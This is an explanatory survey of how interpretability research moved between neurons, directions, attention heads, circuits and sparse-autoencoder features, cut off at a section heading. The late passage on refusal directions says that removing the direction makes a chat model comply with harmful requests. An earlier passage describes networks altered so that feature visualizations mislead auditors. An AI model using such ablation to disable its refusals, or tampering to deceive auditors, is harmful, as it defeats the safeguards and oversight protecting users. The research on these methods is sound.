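# How interpretability changed its basic unit of analysis, and what each change discarded

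## What a unit of analysis is, and the order in which the field took up its units

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers often record the numbers a network computes between input and output, change some of them, and try to describe the computation in terms a person can follow. A large model computes far too many numbers to describe each one, so researchers first choose a kind of object to describe, called the unit of analysis. Since 2012, these units have included single neurons, directions, attention heads, circuits, and features that a second model extracts.

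Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares choosing a unit of analysis to finding the variables in a compiled program. A reader can't understand a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for, and someone who has only the compiled program must first work out which stretches of memory hold variables. Researchers must likewise divide the numbers inside a network into variables, and if two researchers divide them differently, their later findings will be about different variables. When the field moves to a new unit, its older findings stay in the literature in terms that newer work no longer uses. This matters for safety work because people may want to rely for years on a result such as "this unit becomes active when the model deceives", even as the field stops using that unit.

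### Layers, neurons and attention heads

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights and sums the products. Many layers then apply a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer outputs are its activations, which vary with the input.

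Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, meaning a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat everything that follows as additions to that vector, which they call the residual stream. The model runs the stream through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer and then an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the result as a running sum. In slightly simplified notation, the stream after block i is

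$r_i = r_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$

where $a_i$ is what the attention layer adds and $m_i$ is what the MLP layer adds. After the last block the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

An MLP layer works on each token position separately. It expands the stream's vector into a list of hidden units, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and projects the result back to the stream's size. A neuron is one of those hidden units, and its activation is a single number. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron's effect on the stream as its activation times one fixed vector. Researchers can therefore ask what makes a neuron active or what it adds to the stream when it is active, and the answers may differ.

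Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) use "neuron" more broadly in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field organized by unit, applying it to any single coordinate of a layer's output. Arora and colleagues looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, needs for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the parents". Circuits made of hidden MLP units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of coordinates of the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates as their neuron baseline, so some of the evidence that neurons make poor circuit parts was about those coordinates rather than hidden units.

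An attention head moves information from one token position to another, which an MLP layer cannot do. For the current token, the head assigns a weight to each position it can draw on, computes a vector from the residual stream at each of those positions, takes the weighted sum of the vectors, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes. The heads in one attention layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, so researchers can study each head separately. A head is bigger than a neuron, though, because it often works with 64 or 128 numbers at a time.

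### Why the choice of basis matters

A basis is a set of axes along which to read off a vector. Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations on some sentence are (3, 4). These are the readings along the neuron axes. The reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the reading along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0. Both pairs of readings describe the same state of the layer, but the first has two active units and the second has one.

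Suppose that this sentence is in French, and that an English sentence gives the activations (3, −2.25). The first neuron's activation is 3 for both sentences, while the value along the direction is 5 for the French and 0 for the English. A researcher who looks only at the first neuron will probably call it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several seemingly unrelated things, while one who finds the direction has a clean detector of French. But this is no reason to prefer directions in general. If the first neuron instead tracks dogs and the second tracks snow, each neuron has a clear meaning on its own, and the 5 is a mixture of the two. Olah makes the same distinction between a car detector and a "car and cat detector". Few arbitrary mixtures of activations correspond to anything the network uses.

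Sometimes a model's architecture favors one set of axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer does this because it acts on each hidden unit separately. For example, a function that turns negative values into zero changes (3, −2.25) to (3, 0). Along the two rotated directions, the same vector is (0, −3.75), and applying the function to those coordinates gives (0, 0), which is a different vector. No such function acts on the residual stream. As Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the stream, adjust every matrix that connects to it, and leave the model's behavior unchanged, so in theory its individual coordinates have no special meaning. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that the coordinates do have special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training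 algorithm that rescales each dimension separately.

A privileged basis makes neurons plausible units of analysis, but Bereska and Gavves (2024) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* that features in such a basis don't have to align with neurons.

The choice of unit also determines how much a researcher can check. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups of neurons and infinitely many directions. Researchers can test every neuron in turn, but to pick out a direction they need labeled examples or a second model, and the weighting numbers they obtain (0.6 and 0.8 above) were never part of the network. Mueller and colleagues consider this a lasting disadvantage of directions, because each method of finding them introduces its own confounds. They say the disadvantage of neurons is polysemanticity.

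### When each unit came into use

Neurons are the oldest of these units. Mueller and colleagues trace their use to 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues labeled the neurons in very small networks by hand. For deep networks, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, begins its list with Le and colleagues in 2012, followed by Zeiler and Fergus in 2014 and Radford and colleagues in 2017. These early studies found neurons that corresponded closely to concepts, meaning properties that a person can name, such as "dog" or "French text".

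A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's activations that gives a single number. Mueller and colleagues cite the word vectors of Mikolov and colleagues (2013) as an early case of properties that lie along directions rather than single coordinates. Researchers usually find a direction for a concept chosen in advance by training a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labeled examples to predict the concept from the activations. Köhn probed word vectors in 2015, and Hewitt and Manning probed a pretrained language model in 2019.

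A dictionary feature is a direction that a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), finds without labels. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild each activation vector x as $b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, where b is a constant, the $d_i$ are the dictionary's fixed directions, and nearly all the strengths $f_i$ are zero on any one input. The dictionary holds more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken et al. and Cunningham et al. brought the method to language models in 2023. Their work was based on the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

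Vig and colleagues made attention heads a unit of causal study in 2020 by scoring each head on how much it changed the model's output. Elhage and colleagues supplied a mathematical description of attention heads a year later. A circuit is a set of connected units said to carry out one behavior. Arora and colleagues define it as a sparse part of the model's full graph of computations, with units as the nodes and causal influences as the edges. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues built the first well-known circuits in 2020 from the neurons of an image model. Wang and colleagues built theirs from attention heads in 2023, and Marks and colleagues built theirs from dictionary features in 2024.

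Some researchers have recently returned to neurons as the unit of analysis. In January 2026 Arora and colleagues reported that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE features do. Three more arguments for neurons followed that autumn, from Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October, then from Tigges and colleagues, and then from Shone and Dunlap (2026) in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Others have turned to objects larger than a direction. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture, and *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a "geometric turn" in the field.

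| Years | Unit | Works |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2017 | Neuron | Le and colleagues; Zeiler and Fergus; Radford and colleagues |
| 2013 | Direction | Mikolov and colleagues |
| 2015–2019 | Direction found with a probe | Köhn; Hewitt and Manning |
| 2020 | Circuit of neurons | Olah, Cammarata and colleagues |
| 2020–2021 | Attention head | Vig and colleagues; Elhage and colleagues |
| 2023 | Circuit of attention heads | Wang and colleagues |
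| 2023 | Dictionary feature | Bricken and colleagues; Cunningham and colleagues |
| 2024 | Circuit of dictionary features | Marks and colleagues |
| 2024–2026 | Curved or many-dimensional shape | Engels and colleagues; *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* |
| 2026 | Neuron again | Arora and colleagues; Cammarata; Tigges and colleagues; Shone and Dunlap |

The rows overlap, so they are not a series of replacements. Work on directions began a year after the first entry for neurons, and Vig and colleagues scored neurons and heads in the same study. Circuits never competed with neurons as dictionary features did, because a circuit is made of smaller units. Some work on neurons also continued. Tigges and colleagues list examples from 2021, 2022 and 2024, and cite a 2025 paper by Arora and Wu, though they are arguing for neurons and so have reason to stress the continuity. Only a few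 groups have returned to neurons. Shone and Dunlap observe that most current tools rely on learned features, residual-stream directions, or separate models that describe activations in words.

### What can happen to a finding

Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher and historian of science, argued in 1962 that a science does not keep everything when it replaces one framework with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* uses the term Kuhn loss for cases where a later period has no explanation for something that an earlier period had explained by its own standards. For example, classical theory gave a dependable value for a constant in the formula for electric susceptibility, which measures how strongly a substance responds to an electric field. The old quantum theory succeeded with spectra but lost that value, and quantum mechanics later recovered it. *Kuhn Losses Regained*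 (2012) concludes that such losses need not be permanent. Kuhn also held that a worthy successor keeps nearly all of the older theory's power to solve quantitative problems, though it may lose qualitative explanations.

The idea fits interpretability only loosely. Bereska and Gavves call the field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no settled framework to overthrow, and a unit of analysis is smaller than a theory. Still, we can ask what happened to earlier findings each time the unit changed.

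Suppose a study reports a neuron that responds to French text, and the field then turns to dictionary features. The finding carries over if it stays true and usable as first stated and later work relies on it. Researchers restate it if they find the same regularity in the new unit, perhaps as a dictionary feature for French that draws on the old neuron and several others. They drop it if they stop asking about it without having refuted it. A dropped finding is a Kuhn loss only if the old unit explained something that the new one does not. If a later experiment contradicts the finding, that is ordinary correction rather than a loss.

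### Kinds of evidence

Deciding among these outcomes requires knowing what the original evidence could support. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims on a ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. An association shows, for example, that a model's refusal of a request can be predicted from the activations in some layer. If researchers change those activations and the model refuses more often, the intervention shows an effect under the conditions they tried, but not that they have found the mechanism of refusal. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied. Evidence from a lower rung does not support a claim on a higher one.

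Much of the literature offers only the weakest level of evidence. Observing what makes a unit respond shows which inputs accompany its activity, but little about how the unit affects the output. A probe shows that a concept can be read from a layer, but not that the model uses it. An SAE shows that a few parts are enough to approximately reconstruct the activations, and repeated training runs can show whether it finds the same parts each time.

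The next level of evidence comes from interventions, which can show that a unit affects a behavior on the prompts tested. Researchers can ablate a unit by switching it off or fixing it at a constant, or they can use activation patching, which copies its activation from one run of the model into another. For circuits, researchers also report faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behavior.

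Other evidence concerns the units themselves. Toy models are small enough for researchers to know the right answer, so they show what networks can do and under which conditions, though not what large models do. Analyzing one behavior in several units can show which findings depend on the unit. Retesting neurons in newer models can show whether an old failure was due to neurons or to the models and tools then available. Safety tasks show how useful a unit is compared with a simpler method. For example, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Papers and statements from the field show what reasons researchers gave for changing units, and so whether anyone had refuted the older findings.

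*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. An explanation in any unit therefore deserves little confidence until someone has run the same method on an untrained network.

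## Observing what makes a neuron respond

The most direct way to study a neuron is to find the inputs that make it most active and look for what they share. A researcher runs the trained network on many images or sentences, records the neuron's activation on each, sorts the inputs by that number and inspects the top few. If the top nine images all show dog faces, the researcher labels the neuron a dog-face detector. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write the search as

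$x' = \arg\max_{x \in \mathcal{I}} \langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$

Here $\mathcal{I}$ is a set of images from outside the training data, $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations in one layer, and $e_i$ is the axis of neuron i, so the expression in angle brackets is that neuron's activation. Replacing $e_i$ with another direction v gives the top examples for that direction.

A second technique, feature visualization, creates an input instead of finding one. Starting from random noise, a program works out which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, makes those changes, and repeats. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009. It helps distinguish what the neuron responds to from what happens to appear alongside it. Photos of dogs often contain grass, for instance, so sorting photos by activation can't show which of the two the neuron responds to, whereas everything in a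 synthesized image is there because it raised the activation. But Zeiler and Fergus point out in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) that the technique needs a carefully chosen starting image and gives no information about which variations the neuron tolerates.

Both techniques resemble single-cell recording in neuroscience, in which researchers monitor one brain cell while showing an animal or a patient different stimuli. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1967 and 1972 which proposed that the brain represents objects with single selective cells, such as "face cells". In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported a human cell that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. By then many neuroscientists had turned to studying the information that many cells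 carry jointly, and Hu and colleagues think that research on vision networks later followed a very similar path.

### Evidence that neurons match concepts

Most of the early evidence came from convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. A neuron in such a network has a grid of activations, one for each position. Zeiler and Fergus trained one of these networks on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. For a random selection of neurons, they found the nine images that activated each neuron most strongly, then traced each activation back to the pixels responsible. One neuron's nine images seemed to have little in common, but the tracing showed that it responded to the grass in the background. Neurons in the second layer responded to corners and edges, those in the third to textures such as mesh, those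 in the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and those in the fifth to whole objects such as keyboards.

Zeiler and Fergus also used these pictures to find flaws in an earlier network. Its first layer largely missed patterns of medium fineness, and its second layer contained artifacts from coarse sampling. Smaller filters and a finer sampling step reduced both problems and improved the network's accuracy.

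Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced judgment by eye with a score. They assembled images in which people had labeled regions with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colors to whole scenes. For each neuron k they set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, and marked the region $M_k(x)$ of each image where the neuron passes it. They compared that region with $L_c(x)$, the region that people had labeled with concept c:

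$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \dfrac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector of its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04, and summarized a layer by the number of different concepts with a detector.

That threshold is low. If a neuron's marked regions and the "dog" regions each cover 1,000 pixels and share only 100, the ratio is 100/1,900, or about 0.05, and the neuron counts as a dog detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the threshold as unexplained and adds that even the best examples shown reach only about 0.3. Bau and colleagues had already reported that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. They also asked people to check the labels.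 Among neurons that people had already found interpretable in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. The method therefore works best for objects and parts, though even those labels are rough.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied far fewer neurons in much more depth. Its main example is a family of neurons in InceptionV1, another image classifier, that respond to curves at different angles. Feature visualization produces curves, the ImageNet images that activate these neurons most contain curves, and the neurons respond as expected to artificial curves drawn at many angles. When the researchers rotate an image, one neuron's activation falls as the next neuron's rises. Three more arguments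 that these neurons detect curves concern the weights. The incoming weights form a recognizable method for assembling a curve from shorter pieces, and later neurons for circles and spirals use the curve neurons as expected. The researchers could also set all the weights by hand and get neurons that behave much like the originals.

This is the strongest case for any neuron in the early literature, because the weights show how the network computes the response and where it goes next. Olah and colleagues concede that the neurons may still have a rare second function. They believe the same arguments work for "high-low frequency detectors", which they had not expected to find. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other.

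A year later, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match images with text. OpenAI reported that most neurons in the version studied were readily interpretable. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the string "$$$". When the researchers activated it by adding text to a photograph of a dog, the model classified the dog as a piggy bank. The neuron's label helped them predict this mistake, although adding text to an image alters many other neurons too. CLIP can often recognize a photograph taken in San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated shape.

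### Neurons compared with random directions

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues had concluded that meaning lies in the whole space of activations and that neurons are no better than random directions for reading it. They replaced $e_i$ in the formula above with a random direction $v$ and looked at the top images. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one neuron's top images shared a round stroke at the bottom, while a random direction's top images shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results for AlexNet. If they were right, labeling neurons one at a time has little point.

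Bau and colleagues tested this conclusion. They randomly rotated the activations of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and scored the 256 new directions as if they were neurons. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it would have stayed about the same if all directions were equally interpretable. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops.

The rotation discards no information, since a later layer can undo it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, 2017) retrained the upper layers of an AlexNet on rotated activations and got 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. They also repeated the scoring experiment ten times on each of two AlexNets trained on different data, and the number of detectors fell in both.

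The two findings are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether a direction's top few images look alike, while Bau and colleagues asked whether its strong activations coincide with a concept across a whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues found directions that pass the first test but do worse on the second. For heads, the top images of a rotated direction look highly consistent, yet the direction overlaps less with the labeled heads than the best neuron does. Coherent top images are therefore easy to get from almost any direction and are weak evidence that the direction matters. *Network Dissection* has the better evidence on whether neurons are special, because it includes a count that could have given the opposite result.

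That evidence compares neurons only with random directions, so it doesn't show whether a direction chosen to fit a concept would do better than any neuron. The advantage of neurons over random directions depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet trained with batch normalization, a common method that rescales activations. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easy for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

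### Neurons that respond to several things

Other researchers kept finding neurons that no single label fits. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows one whose synthesized image blends a yellow dog with a bathtub. The best-known case is InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that cats and cars might share some subtle visual property, because feature visualization showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. Cammarata, a coauthor, disowned their interpretation in 2026.

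Such neurons make the weights especially hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues thought they could see how the mixtures arose. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a car detector that responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally pure car detector, and the car signal instead goes to several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since a network can tell cars and dogs apart later as long as they rarely appear together.

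This was weak evidence for a general principle. Cammarata has since written that it was the only such circuit the team published and the only one Cammarata ever saw. But mixed neurons exist whether or not the explanation is right, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites them as one of the main reasons for preferring directions to neurons.

### Labels that change with the data or the tool

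In language models, researchers using this method could confidently give the same neuron different labels depending on the text they chose. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran sentences from four sources through BERT, a language model from 2018. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about events and began with a date. In novels, they were about people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

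To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list was random or came from the top of a neuron or a direction:

| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The neurons had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four sources. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer an explanation that also fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of similar sentences. Each source of text occupies its own region, so it supplies a different cluster. Some patterns held across sources, but fewer than one would expect from looking at a single source.

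*Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes this study as a result about the individual neurons of BERT. But the study's "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer outputs for a special token, so they are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP layer. The stream's axes have no special role in theory, so it is not surprising that random directions do as well. The experiment shows that top examples from a single dataset can mislead, whichever unit a researcher is studying, but it does not show that MLP neurons are worse than directions.

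*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that researchers may avoid the illusion by using varied text and by choosing neurons that promote one particular next word, since these are likely to behave more consistently. It acknowledges that a neuron might still reach its highest activations only in one kind of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises the worry again, asking which texts the recent claims for neurons are based on and proposing tests with gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

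Feature visualization needs no dataset, but its images can be made misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which a neuron's visualization is unrelated to its normal behavior. They added a small classifier that distinguishes natural photographs from the synthetic images that arise during visualization. One altered neuron responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Altering every neuron in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method made all 512 neurons in a layer of another network produce nearly identical visualizations, with no change in accuracy.

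These results require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter mainly where a developer might want to deceive an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined ordinary networks. If a synthesized cat image explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same neurons in the intermediate layers as a photograph of a cat does. They found that the network processes the two along largely different paths. They still regard visualizations as useful. The curve neurons show how they can be, because the photographs, drawings and weights all supported what the synthesized images suggested.

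In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the naming step. They used GPT-4 to analyze the neurons of GPT-2, a much older model, as Willison notes in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second run of GPT-4 used only the description to predict the neuron's activations on further text, and the score measured how well those predictions tracked the real values. This is a harder test than looking for a pattern, because a plausible description can still predict badly. Most of the descriptions did predict badly, and Cammarata reports that about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

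A neuron may score low because it has no simple meaning, because GPT-4 missed that meaning, or because the description covers only the strongest activations. The last can happen because some neurons respond to different things at different strengths. Goh and colleagues had found CLIP neurons that activate moderately for one kind of image and strongly for another. The 1.7% figure therefore depends on both GPT-2's neurons and the 2023 tools. Even so, neurons looked like a poor unit of analysis, both from this figure and from the very low marks that human raters gave most neurons in a small language model that year.

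### From response to use

Zeiler and Fergus incidentally recorded cases where a neuron responded to one part of an image while the network relied on another. They slid a gray square across photographs and measured both the activity of a strongly active neuron and the probability of the correct class. In one photograph, the neuron responded most to the text on a car, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. In another, the neuron responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on the dog.

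Feature visualization does not show what a neuron causes later in the network either. Olah and colleagues say that it establishes a causal link, and it does, but only from the image to the neuron. Hu and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues in which a neuron's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the task. They also cite later work by Bau and colleagues in which altering some interpretable neurons did change a model's output. Researchers can therefore use labels to choose neurons that may be worth switching off, but not to predict what will happen when they do.

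### What the field left behind

When neurons lost favor, researchers stopped adding to some kinds of work that nobody had refuted, including public catalogues. In 2020 OpenAI's *Microscope* published pictures of every significant neuron in eight vision models and gave each neuron its own link. A reader who saw a claim that neuron 4c:447 of InceptionV1 detects cars using a wheel neuron and a window neuron could look up all three within seconds. The Next Web (2020) quotes the site's aim of "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison, and OpenAI added a CLIP model the following year. Catalogues still exist, but in 2026 the featured releases on Neuronpedia, a public site, are mostly sparse autoencoders and related models. Their entries describe dictionary features, so a claim about neuron 4c:447 has no counterpart there.

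Another was reading weights by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) worked out the curve-detecting procedure from InceptionV1's weights and used it to build artificial curve neurons from scratch. The method works only when the neurons at both ends of a connection have clear meanings. Once researchers believed that most neurons mixed several meanings, the weights between them seemed unreadable too. Cammarata complains that the newer approach usually ignores the original network. But researchers have since found the curve neurons again using other units of analysis.

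The language-model studies that turned people against neurons as a unit of analysis also left some vision results without follow-up. Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network to recognize scenes and checked whether its neurons' labels still applied. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of 256 neurons kept their concept. Of the 117 that changed, all but eight moved to a concept similar in shape, texture, color or type of object, as when a dog neuron became a horse neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested one fixed version of BERT, and Bills and colleagues scored the neurons of a finished GPT-2, so neither study could show how long a neuron's label lasts when a language model is trained further.

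## Finding directions with labelled examples

To look for a direction like the one Goh and colleagues suspected CLIP uses for San Francisco, a researcher runs the model on some inputs that contain the concept and some that don't, and records the activations in one layer. Researchers commonly turn these labelled activations into a direction in one of two ways.

One is to subtract the average for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it:

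$v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$

The other is to train a linear probe, which estimates the probability that the concept is present:

$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$

Here h is the list of activations, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p fits the labels, and the trained w is the direction.

The two methods can disagree. Suppose a layer has two neurons that respond to French but also to the length of a sentence:

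| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short French | 4 | 1 |
| Long French | 6 | 3 |
| Short English | 1 | 0 |
| Long English | 3 | 2 |

The French average is (5, 2) and the English average is (2, 1), so the difference is v = (3, 1). But the probe that separates the languages by the widest margin has weights proportional to (1, −1), because neuron 1 minus neuron 2 is 3 for both French sentences and 1 for both English ones. The probe gives neuron 2 a negative weight, even though it is more active for French on average, because subtracting it cancels the effect of length. Someone who took the probe's weights as a description of French would wrongly conclude that neuron 2 is less active for French.

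The difference matters more when researchers use a direction to change the model. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running, and the later layers then work from the altered values:

$h' = h + \alpha v$

With α = 1, adding v to the short English sentence's activations changes them from (1, 0) to (4, 1), the same as those of the short French sentence. Adding the probe's weights instead gives (2, −1). The probe would classify the result as French, but no sentence in the table produces activations like these, and it is hard to guess what later layers would do with them.

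In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that the two directions are different kinds of mathematical object, even though software stores both as lists of the same length. The direction v is a displacement between activations, while the probe's direction w measures them. If we rescale neuron 1 so that all its activations double, the first entry of v doubles too, but the first entry of w has to halve to keep the probe's readings the same.

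### From word vectors to refusal

The oldest well-known example comes from Mikolov and colleagues, who found in 2013, without using a classifier, that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". This suggests a single direction for gender. But how well the pattern holds depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors scored 75% on an early collection of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

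Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a probe to every layer of several image classifiers. In ResNet-50, a probe on the raw image misclassified 99% of validation images, and the error fell almost steadily with depth, to 31% near the end. No layer can add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but later layers make the information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio also found that probes can do well on layers that have learned nothing. In a small, untrained digit classifier, passing the image through the random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

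They were asking about the classes the network had been trained to predict. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users bring their own concepts. A user might gather about 30 pictures of striped things and some random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate their activations, and take the direction perpendicular to the boundary, called a concept activation vector. To find out whether stripes matter to the network's idea of a zebra, Kim and colleagues computed, for each zebra photograph x,

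$S(x) = \nabla s_{\text{zebra}}(h(x)) \cdot v$

which is the rate at which the zebra score $s$ rises as the activations move a tiny distance along v. The result for the whole class is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. Since any two sets of pictures yield some vector, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and kept only concepts whose share differed consistently from one half.

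Later work on language models has mostly found directions by taking the difference between average activations on two sets of examples. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusal by comparing a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing everything along it made the model comply with harmful ones. Yao and colleagues point out that these are different uses of the direction, because the vector's length matters only when adding it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues extended the approach to traits such as sycophancy, calling the directions persona vectors and using them to monitor and steer models.

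### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) replaces labeled examples with the model's own vocabulary. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction in each layer for every token the model can produce. If we change the residual stream slightly at layer ℓ and position t, the final layer changes at that position and at later ones. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes these changes, and the researchers averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

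$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by the matrix that converts the final stream into token scores gives one direction per token. A strong reading along the "spider" direction means that, on average over many contexts, such activations make the model more likely to produce "spider" now or later.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" had a strong reading in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the readings for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step, swaps like this produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

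Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom Anthropic had invited to comment, replicated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts for the average. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), Nanda recommends the Jacobian lens for suggesting hypotheses about a model but not for confirming them. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the older logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The logit lens applies the final conversion directly to an intermediate layer. For larger models, one weakness may be the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives, and they got better readings by grouping similar activations and largely discarding the bad groups.

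### What "linear" means

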